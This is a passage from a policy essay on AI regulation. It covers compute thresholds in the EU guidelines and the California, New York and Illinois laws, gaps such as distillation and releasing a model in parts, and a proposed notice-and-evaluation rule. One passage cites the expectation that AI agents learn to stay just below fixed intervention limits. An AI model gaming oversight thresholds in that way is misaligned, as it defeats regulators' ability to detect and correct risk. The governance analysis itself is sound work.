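Pistillo and Villalobos finished their study of gaps in compute thresholds before the Commission published its guidelines. They looked at four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in its training compute. The Commission has since dealt with some of them:

| Technique | What Pistillo and Villalobos recommended | What the Commission decided |
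|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one round or several | Providers count all their own fine-tuning; others become providers above a third |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, or cover the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold | Leaves out the teacher's training |
| Expanding a model | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | Counts the original and the added training, with no allowance for the saving |
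| Using more compute to answer each request | Convert it into training compute and add it | Does not include it |

In the EU, unlike the United States, fine-tuning probably counted already, but it was unclear whether every small amount did. Pistillo and Villalobos thought counting all of it would be impractical, because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute and the website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The Commission's approach meets most of that concern, because providers count their own training, which they have records of, and the thousands of people who make small changes to other companies' models don't have to count anything.

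Modifications between 15% and a third are harder to assess. The Commission expects a modification of more than a third to change a model significantly, but cites no experiment showing that one of 20% or 30% would not.

Expanding a model means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained one and then training the larger model. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, expanded models performed as well as models trained from scratch while using about half the compute. The original training and the expansion might each use less than 10^25 but exceed it together. The guidelines cover this case because they count the compute used to train the existing weights. But an expanded model trained with a total of 5 × 10^24 could perform like an ordinary model trained with 10^25 and still fall below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggested lowering the EU threshold to 5 ×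 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious, but the Commission adopted neither.

The largest remaining gap is distillation. Assuming it cuts training compute tenfold, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold for student models to 10^24, which would just about cover the student in the earlier example. They were especially concerned about a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student.

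The guidelines may partly cover that case in another way. Under them, an unreleased model can count as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service the developer offers to others. A teacher model that generates the training data for a commercial student model might meet that condition, and the developer would then have the heavier duties for the teacher, though not for the student. The developer could reply that the Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

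Distillation also makes false reports harder to notice. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This is a sensible way to look for undeclared training, but it would also flag distilled models whose providers had followed the guidelines.

### Hooker's objection and the power to designate

The AI researcher Sara Hooker sees these gaps as a reason to doubt compute thresholds altogether. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk, because many improvements "dramatically improve performance" without adding to training compute. One such improvement is to let a model use more compute each time it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using still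 more per request can replace an even larger increase.

Erben and colleagues give further evidence for her view. In one study, specialized fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, with only about 2% more compute. They agree that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. But they note that small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, and they know of no better metric that regulators can use before a model is released. They would use the threshold only to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising it to 10^26, which would put the merged model, at 1.7 × 10^25, below it.

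The Act partly addresses Hooker's criticism by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk whatever its training compute. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it can consider benchmark results and how widely people use the model. A distilled student model with a total of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP could be designated if it performed well enough.

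Designation is less useful for a group of models. The Commission designates individual models, so it would have to treat four separate models as one before it could designate the combination, and the guidelines do not suggest that it can. Somebody must also notice the model and collect evidence before the Commission can designate it. The heavier duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, whereas a provider that crosses the compute threshold takes them on immediately, often before the model is finished.

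The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The provider of an open-weight model that is designated late could still have to assess the risks and report incidents, but a recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

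## What US state AI laws count across models and companies

The federal reporting threshold for large AI models ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, each with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's. All three laws combine the revenue of companies under common control. They also add up the operations a developer uses on one model, but not across different models.

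Suppose a developer trains three components separately, using 5 × 10^25 operations for each, and publishes the weights of all three for people to use together. Each component is at half the threshold, but the total is 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

### The vetoed bill that covered combinations

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It would also have covered "covered model derivatives", which, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, included fine-tuned versions, modified and unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software. Fine-tuning had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

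If a company had connected a covered model to a search engine and some laboratory software, the combination would have been a derivative. But the bill would not have added together three components that were each too small to be a covered model, because a derivative had to come from a covered model. If one of those three had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, a package containing all three would have been a derivative.

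Quist's keystone principle fails in the same way when no single piece is important enough to keep secret.

### What California's SB 53 adds up

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) or other "material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and another 10^25 for an update two years later, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the updated model crosses the threshold. The law sets no time limit on which operations count, so waiting longer between updates doesn't reduce the total.

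A company that trains such a model, or starts training one it intends to take past the threshold, is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

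SB 53 does not add the three components together. A developer that had trained nothing larger would not be a frontier developer. The revenue test only separates large frontier developers from smaller ones, so a company with revenue of $50 billion could publish the components without taking on any of these duties.

If the company also had a frontier model, little would change. It would be a frontier developer, but its main duties would concern that model. It would not have to publish a report on the components, and the law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

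The law's definition of catastrophic risk takes some account of combinations. When someone combines a frontier model with other software and causes a disaster, the harm counts if the frontier model materially contributed to it. As under SB 1047, at least one part of the combination must be a frontier model.

The result for the same 1.5 × 10^26 operations depends on how the developer used them:

| What the developer does | Is there a frontier model? |
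|---|---|
| Trains one model with all the operations | Yes |
| Trains three models in sequence, each starting from the last one's weights | Yes, the third |
| Trains three components separately and publishes them | No |
| Trains three components separately and merges them | Unclear |

In the second row, the second model doesn't meet the threshold because its total is exactly 10^26 and the law requires more than that. The last row is unclear because SB 53 refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model" and doesn't mention merging. An official could call the merger a material modification and count the training behind all three components, as the European Commission would, but the law's wording doesn't clearly require this.

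### New York's lost rule on distillation

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally broader, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that text defined two kinds of frontier model. The first took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The second was distilled from one of these at a computing cost of more than $5 million. The State Senate's original version of the bill had covered distilled models at any cost.

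The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Adding up spending across models rarely mattered, because anyone who trained a frontier model of the first kind had already spent more than $100 million on it. It made a difference only to a company that distilled other developers' models, which would have needed seventeen models at $6 million each to pass $100 million.

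The 2025 text would not have added the three components together either. None was a frontier model, so spending on them would not have counted toward the aggregate. But if the developer had distilled all three from its own frontier model, and each had cost more than $5 million, the law would have covered each of them even though they were small.

Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

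The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, replaces the 2025 text with definitions that closely follow California's. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the rule on distillation and both tests of computing cost. It counts later modifications toward the threshold and uses the same $500 million revenue test as California. A developer that distilled three small models from its own frontier model would still have duties for the large model, but the small ones would no longer be frontier models. The three separately trained components also remain outside the law.

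### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the threshold is again 10^26 operations, including later modifications, and the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue. Illinois therefore doesn't add the three components together.

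The main difference is that Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on what developers say about themselves.

An auditor might notice that a developer had left a year of fine-tuning out of a model's total, which an outsider would struggle to discover. But only large frontier developers must be audited. A company that had published only the three components would not have to be audited, nor would a frontier developer with revenue of $300 million.

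### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that these laws should set their thresholds by company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The developer's duties could then extend to all its risky activities, including how it guards research secrets and checks new employees.

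One of their examples is close to a compilation test. A developer has a powerful model that can carry out long tasks on its own but contains no dangerous unpublished biological information, and a much weaker model that contains some. Using the two together could create serious risks that neither creates alone. They also question whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

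A law based on models has to define where one model ends and another begins. Developers build new models by fine-tuning and combining old ones, so any definition will either require a report for every small change or miss some important ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company's duties should be, but they give an example that avoids this problem. A law might require the company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities it has found in the models or systems it is training, storing or using, and to disclose major decisions between those dates. These duties would be the same whether the company called its product one model or several.

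Such a rule would work well for the three components if a covered company published them. No official would have to add up their training or decide whether they were one product. The company would have to report any dangerous capability it found by running them together. If it never ran them together, it would have nothing to report, so the law would also have to specify what the company must test.

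Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will remain a useful measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, the smaller of the o1 models released in 2024, beat many leading models in mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. The threshold may also cover too many models. Only a handful exceed it now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

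They compare AI companies to banks, whose products change too quickly for regulators to approve one at a time. Regulators can approve each drug because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks fits a company that runs its models on its own servers and changes them every few weeks. It fits an open-weight release less well, since the developer cannot recall the weights. Regular supervision would still help before the release, when the company could change its plans.

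A law could also use a model to determine which companies it covers, and then regulate everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. The state laws partly do this by requiring large frontier developers to have plans for internal governance and security, but those plans apply to frontier models. If the legislatures extended the plans and risk assessments to all of a covered company's general-purpose models, the laws would cover the three components whenever their developer also had a frontier model.

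### Dividing the company instead

A company-level threshold gives developers a reason to split up. To stay under a $1 billion limit, for example, a developer could put $400 million of research into each of three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American courts and regulators have long dealt with this problem. Judges can hold owners responsible for a company they used as a front, and labor law can treat several closely connected companies as one employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a split to be obvious, since only a few firms work on the most advanced models.

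The state laws add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner. If a parent owns three subsidiaries that each earn $200 million, their combined revenue is at least $600 million, which makes any frontier developer among them a large frontier developer. This suits AI better than FinCEN's presumption that such companies are independent, because a parent can move people and computers between subsidiaries while keeping their accounts separate.

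The word "control" will still cause disputes because SB 53 gives no percentage, unlike the data rule, which uses half of a company's ownership. It is unclear whether an investor with 40% of the shares and several board seats is an affiliate. New York may have some evidence of who controls a developer, because every large frontier developer there must file a statement of its owners. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5%.

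The affiliate rule also combines only revenue, not computing. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company trains it further with 5 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which is over the threshold of 10^26. But California defines a frontier developer partly by how much computing "the person has used", and neither company alone has exceeded the threshold. The state could argue that the sister company's total includes the original training run, and the text supports that reading too.

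New York could more easily treat the two subsidiaries as one developer because its law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's own list of definitions has nothing similar. New York's definition might also cover two unrelated companies that had agreed to share the work. If three cooperating companies each trained one of the three components, they might count as one person, but the law would still not add the components together, because each would be a separate model below the threshold.

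### Small developers and new entrants

A more serious objection is that a test of company size misses small developers. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million. If that much computing cost that amount, the three components would cost $150 million to train. With early experiments included, computing might cost four times that, or $600 million. A company that did nothing else could stay below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, depending on its other costs. They offer that figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose a lower one, but a lower threshold would cover more start-ups.

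Revenue is a worse test than spending for new entrants. A start-up could raise $3 billion, spend most of it on training and give its first model away. In California it would be a frontier developer, but with no revenue in the previous year it would not be a large one, so it would not need a plan for catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. The affiliate rule partly solves this problem, since a laboratory that gives its models away may belong to a company that earns billions from something else.

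A spending test also counts spending only within a set period. A developer that spent $900 million in each of two calendar years would not qualify in either, despite spending $1.8 billion in total. Spreading activity over time is probably less of a problem here than with cash, because AI developers are usually in a hurry.

If dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think company regulation would still be necessary for the leading firms, though it might not be enough. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

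The definitions could change before that. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Before training begins, an accountant can confirm last year's revenue, but nobody can yet confirm what three unfinished components will be able to do together.

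## Applying the tests to a model released in parts

The closest published proposal to a rule on split releases is an accounting standard. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers seven principles for counting the computing and money that went into an AI system. It would exclude models and data that anyone can download free, partly because records of their development are often inconsistent. But a developer could exploit that exemption by publishing a half-finished model, then treating it as a free resource. The paper therefore suggests that regulators still count anything the developer itself released openly in, say, the six months before it began work on the new model.

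Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, publishes it in January, and starts training it further in April with another 5 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws. If the developer had waited until August, the base model's operations would no longer have counted. Casper and colleagues also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners could not stay below a threshold by taking turns to train and publish the same model.

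They count everything that went into the "final AI system", which may contain several models. If a developer trained three components with 5 × 10^25 operations each, assembled them and sold the result, all 1.5 × 10^26 operations would count. If it published them separately and left users to assemble them, it would have no final system of its own to count.

Other authors cover other parts of the problem, such as repeated fine-tuning or responsibility for a modified model. The five scenarios and the candidate rule below do not come from any of these proposals. They apply the older legal tests to a new case, and no court or legislature has tried them.

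### Five releases

Assume that a law requires developers to evaluate any model above 10^26 operations for dangerous capabilities, and to report the results before releasing it.

- Deliberate split: a developer plans to release one large model. A manager writes to colleagues that one model would need a report and three smaller ones would not. The developer changes its plan and publishes three components over six months, each trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.
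- Modular design: another developer publishes three components of the same size on the same dates. Its engineers chose this design because most customers need only one of the three and cannot afford to run a larger model.
- Outside assembler: three developers who have never been in contact publish one such component each, and a fourth person combines them.
- Corporate family: three subsidiaries of the same parent publish one component each.
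- Steady upgrades: a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then an upgrade every month for a year. Each upgrade takes another 4 × 10^24.

| Release | Does a purpose test apply? | Does an aggregation rule apply? | Does a compilation test apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate split | Yes | Yes | Only if the combination can do something dangerous that no component can |
| Modular design | No | Yes | Same as for the deliberate split |
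| Outside assembler | No | Only if the rule adds up the work of strangers | Same, but it is unclear who has to do the testing |
| Corporate family | Only with evidence that the parent wanted to avoid the duty | Yes, if the rule includes affiliates | Same as for the deliberate split |
| Steady upgrades | Only with evidence that the developer wanted to avoid the duty | Yes, from the sixth upgrade | Only if the upgraded model can do something dangerous that the original could not |

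The purpose test treats the first two developers differently, although they publish identical components. Purpose is a fair basis for deciding whom to punish, but a criminal who downloads the components can do the same things with either set.

The aggregation rule treats the first two developers alike. Unless it is limited to related components, it would also apply to a developer whose three models are unrelated.

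The steady upgrades show that one aggregation window will not suit every release. The fifth upgrade brings the total to exactly 10^26, and the sixth brings it to 1.04 × 10^26. Under a 12-month window like the data rule's, the original model would drop out of the total after a year, even though every later version still contained it. Upgrades should therefore count together with the model they upgrade, however old it is, as they already do under California's law, and a window makes sense only for separate components.

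The compilation test needs a fixed point of comparison for upgrades. If evaluators compared each version only with the previous month's, they might never find a significant change. They should compare each version with the last one they fully evaluated.

### Capabilities do not add like dollars

Suppose a task has three steps, and a system fails unless it gets all of them right. Each of three components succeeds 90% of the time at one step and 10% of the time at the other two. If each is good at a different step, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, the results are:

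one component alone: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%

all three, each doing the step it is good at: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%

The combination is 81 times as likely to succeed as any of its parts. But if all three components are good at the same step, dividing the steps among them leaves the success rate at 0.9%. Both sets took a total of 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, so we cannot distinguish them by that total.

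*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that human-level general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents. It gives the example of a financial report. One agent searches for company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyzes the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone. The paper suggests looking for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This criterion is close to a compilation test, though it tests for general ability rather than the particular dangers a safety law would cover.

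For a release in parts, evaluators could give the same tasks to each component, to the assembled system, and to the best system already public. Comparing against the public system answers Quist's objection about facts that an adversary could collect anyway. If people can already download something equally dangerous, holding back these components would achieve little.

The evaluators would also have to choose which combinations to test. Three components can form four combinations of two or more, but ten can form 1,013. Outside models add far more. Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and a new component could be paired with any of them. A workable rule would cover only combinations that the developer designed, tested or advertised. American export officials similarly based a rule for circuit boards on what the manufacturer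 had designed the boards to do together.

The result can also go out of date even if the components don't change. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that better routing and communication alone can make a group of agents begin to coordinate. Tests of the individual agents would not detect the change. Tomašev and colleagues also think that a better program for assigning tasks could cause a sudden jump in a group's abilities. An evaluation therefore shows what the components can do with the coordinating software available at the time, and if the weights are open, somebody may write better software the following year.

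Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law applies only once somebody finds a danger, developers would have an incentive not to investigate their own models.

A rule can avoid this by using compute to decide who must run an evaluation, and the evaluation to decide what happens next. The first step can be simple. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, imagines a start-up that plans a training run at four times the legal threshold. The company's own engineers and lawyers can see that the law covers it, without waiting for an official's judgment.

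But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a broader definition that President Biden's 2023 order on AI used alongside its compute threshold, which included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. A law could similarly cover components that people could easily combine into a dangerous system. Such a rule would describe the concern better than a compute threshold does, but developers would have to guess what a court would consider easy.

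### Why the duty must come before release

*The Closing Window* says that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and the weights of the top open models total only about a terabyte. Even if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, checking that nobody had copied them further would be extremely hard.

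Punishing the developer afterwards might deter others, but it would not remove any copies of the model. It would also be hard to make the punishment fit the harm, since the damage could greatly exceed what a small company owns.

Releasing a model in parts gives officials an opportunity that a single release does not. If the danger depends on all three components, nobody can assemble the dangerous system until the last one is public. The developer can evaluate the full set before releasing the last component and hold that component back, much as the army could have protected its battalion by withholding the photograph of the helicopters.

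This protection is limited because another developer could train a substitute for the missing component. In the example, that would take a third of the original compute, and less as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest rate, a component that took 5 × 10^25 operations would take only about 10^25 after 18 months. A developer who already plans a set of components should therefore tell officials before releasing the first.

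Developers can also open up access gradually. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that this lets them watch for risks and adjust safeguards before a full open release. A developer releasing a model in parts could first run the assembled system on its own servers, where it can cut off users who misuse it. This would reveal problems that the evaluators missed, though a criminal could wait to misuse the model until the weights are released.

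### Proving purpose when modular design is normal

The messages make the deliberate split an easy case, but prosecutors would rarely have such evidence. Developers have many ordinary reasons to build in parts. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the most advanced models are too expensive for most tasks, which creates demand for cheaper, specialized models and for software that chooses among them. Separation can also be a safety measure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes "split deployment", in which part of a model runs on the user's device and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Researchers do not yet know how much of a model a developer must keep private for this to work, but it would be perverse to treat the attempt as evidence of a crime.

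A prosecutor without incriminating messages could look for the kinds of evidence used in cash cases. For example, a developer might have abandoned a single-model design soon after learning about the threshold. Three components at 9.9 × 10^25 operations each would look more suspicious than three at 5 × 10^25, although a developer who wanted only to obey the law might also stop just below the threshold.

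Justice Blackmun's distinction in *Ratzlaf* helps here too. The test is what the developer would have released without the threshold. In the deliberate split, it would have released one model, so it did divide something. In the modular design, it would have released the same three components, even if its lawyer welcomed the fact that they needed no report.

A purpose test would still tend to punish developers who write down their reasons and miss those who discuss them only in person. It would also put engineers in a difficult position, because a remark that a design "keeps us under the threshold" could be a warning, a joke or an admission of intent. These are good reasons to use the test only as a backstop.

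Tomašev and colleagues suggest another defense for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They would hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, as financial auditors do, because they expect agents to learn to stay just below fixed limits. A legislature cannot reasonably hide a threshold from people it may punish for avoiding it, but evaluators can keep their test questions secret so that developers cannot prepare a set of components to fail the tests.

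### Open research and free speech

A rule that counted everybody's components together would heavily burden open research. A graduate student who connected four downloaded models would have to find out how each was trained, and the records might not exist. She might also have to report computing work that other people had done at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for other people's open models, which would free her from both requirements.

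The burden is much smaller if each developer counts only its own work. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training with 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, which few universities could pay. To keep small developers exempt as computing gets cheaper, the statute could set an initial threshold and let an agency change it. LawAI notes that a regulator can usually revise a number much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

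In the United States, a developer might also argue that publishing weights is speech. Weights are numbers that people mostly run instead of read, so it is uncertain how far a court would accept this argument. But researchers also study weights, and publish them so that others can check their results. A law that required official permission before publication would resemble the injunction in the *Progressive* case, which rested on one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

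A duty to give notice is easier to defend if the developer can publish after a fixed period unless a court intervenes. The duty would depend on the amount of computing, not on anyone's opinions. The government would also have better evidence than it usually has in mosaic cases, where Pozen complained that nobody could disprove its claims, because it could show a judge in private what the assembled system had done. A court might still object to the delay, or to making a developer report on its own work, so the period should be short and the required report narrow.

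### A candidate rule

The following rule combines an aggregation rule, a compilation test and a purpose test. The numbers are only illustrations.

1. A developer adds up the training compute of related components that it and its affiliates release openly within any 18 months. Components are related if the developer or an affiliate designed, tested or advertised them to work together. Training that several components share counts once, and upgrades always count with the model they upgrade.
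2. If the developer plans a set whose total will exceed 10^26 operations, it notifies an agency 30 days before releasing the first component. If it had no such plan, it gives notice 30 days before the release that takes the total past the threshold.
3. Before releasing the component that takes the total past the threshold, the developer evaluates the components separately and together. It sends the agency the results at least 30 days before that release. The agency can delay the release further only if it persuades a court that the assembled system, or any component, is dangerous enough to meet a standard set in advance.
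4. A developer that gives notice and evaluates its components in good faith commits no offense by releasing them separately, even if it makes an honest mistake.
5. It is an offense to divide a release, postpone part of it or move it to another company for the purpose of avoiding these duties.

The definition of "related" matters most, because a developer has to know in advance whether the duty applies. Orin Kerr objected to the mosaic approach in police cases because officers could not know in advance whether it applied to them. But developers can usually check their own designs, tests and advertising. A developer could still say nothing about how its components fit together, but its engineers would probably have tested them together, which would be enough to make the components related.

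The 18-month window is based on an assumption in Seferis and Fist's work on cloud records that a model which took much longer to train would be out of date. A dangerous component is still dangerous after 18 months, but by then other developers can probably reproduce it much more cheaply, so counting it would offer less protection.

The notice could use the itemized format that Casper and colleagues recommend. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, the compute it used, any estimates, and the reasons for leaving anything out. The notice should be confidential, since Casper and colleagues warn that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates a security risk.

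Rule 3 applies whether the danger comes from a single component or from the combination. A strict compilation test would overlook a component that was dangerous by itself, because the combination would reveal nothing new. This is not a problem in secrecy law, because officials can classify the single item. When a model is released in parts, however, each component is below the ordinary threshold, so there may be no other rule that covers it.

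Legislators could borrow a standard of danger from *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. A draft dated July 22, 2026 defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. On that description, the law would not cover a developer because it trained three components at half the threshold each. The bill would also override state law in three areas, so it might displace the candidate rule in a state that had adopted it.

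The safe harbor in rule 4 gives developers a reason to report doubtful cases. It should not protect a developer that falsifies its results or deliberately runs a weak test. Rule 5 should state whether prosecutors must prove that the developer knew splitting was illegal, because the Supreme Court had to decide that question for cash transactions in *Ratzlaf*. Requiring only knowledge of the notice duty would be reasonable, since companies that spend $100 million on training can afford legal advice. The usual penalty should be a fine that increases with the danger of the assembled system, to avoid penalties unrelated to harm, such as the seizures of lawfully earned cash.

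### Testing the rule

| Release | Are notice and an evaluation due? | Is there an offense? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate split | Yes | Not if the developer gives notice; yes if it hides the plan to avoid doing so |
| Modular design | Yes | No |
| Outside assembler | No | No |
| Corporate family | Yes, for the three subsidiaries together | Only if they try to avoid giving notice |
| Steady upgrades | Yes, before the sixth upgrade | No |

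In the deliberate split, the manager's plan no longer works, because the three components have the same total as one model. Officials can require an evaluation without her messages. They would need the messages only if the developer concealed that the components were related or spread the releases over more than 18 months.

The corporate family also has to give notice, whereas the state laws combine affiliates' revenue but not their computing. The legislature could extend the rule to unrelated companies that have a formal agreement, as Casper and colleagues suggest. If companies secretly agreed to release one component each to avoid giving notice, prosecutors would have to rely on the purpose offense.

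The steady upgrades raise the question of how often to repeat the evaluation. A new one every month would be excessive, but the developer could use Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% limit for fine-tuning. They derived it from a scaling law, under which a 2% fall in a model's test error requires compute to increase by a factor of:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

If the developer repeated the evaluation whenever upgrades added more than 15% of the compute used for the last evaluated version, the next evaluation would be due before the tenth upgrade. By then, four more upgrades would have added 1.6 × 10^25 operations to the 1.04 × 10^26 used for that version.

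The limit would miss some important changes. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The developer should also have to report any dangerous new ability it finds between evaluations, although this would bring back part of the incentive not to look for such abilities.

The rule fails for the outside assembler because none of the three original developers passes the threshold and the assembler has trained nothing. Ball's draft statute would make anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the resulting model. That could cover someone who merges the components, but apparently not someone who leaves them unchanged and connects them with software. Even a wider definition would help little against a criminal assembler, who would not file a notice.

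An agency could test popular combinations of components itself and warn developers if a component they were about to publish would make a combination dangerous. It could do nothing about components already public. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack, to prepare for a world in which many people have dangerous models. That protection would help however the attacker had obtained the model.

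### Who would bear the errors

When the rule applies to a harmless set of components, the developer has to pay for an evaluation and may have to delay a release to its users. This would happen to the modular developer although it had done nothing wrong. Large companies could absorb the expense and delay more easily than a start-up that had spent most of its money on training. A 30-day wait could also be harmful if an upgrade fixed a security flaw, so urgent repairs need an exception. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor, and the same condition would suit repairs.

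When the rule misses a dangerous combination, the victims of its misuse bear the loss. They would also bear the loss from an honest mistake in an evaluation, because the safe harbor protects the developer from prosecution. The safe harbor should not prevent victims from suing for compensation under other laws, though a lawsuit would be worth little if the developer had no money.

Accepting more errors of the first kind is reasonable, because a delay ends after a month and an open release cannot be undone. But this argument, like Judge Warren's against *The Progressive*, has no natural limit unless somebody estimates how likely the harm is.

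The agency should therefore publish how many sets developers have evaluated and how many turned out to be dangerous. If none of the first 100 were dangerous, and they were typical of later ones, the true share would probably be below 3%. Legislators could then decide whether a risk of that size justified the delays. The rule should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it, since developers will complain about the burden, while nobody may notice an accident that the rule prevented.
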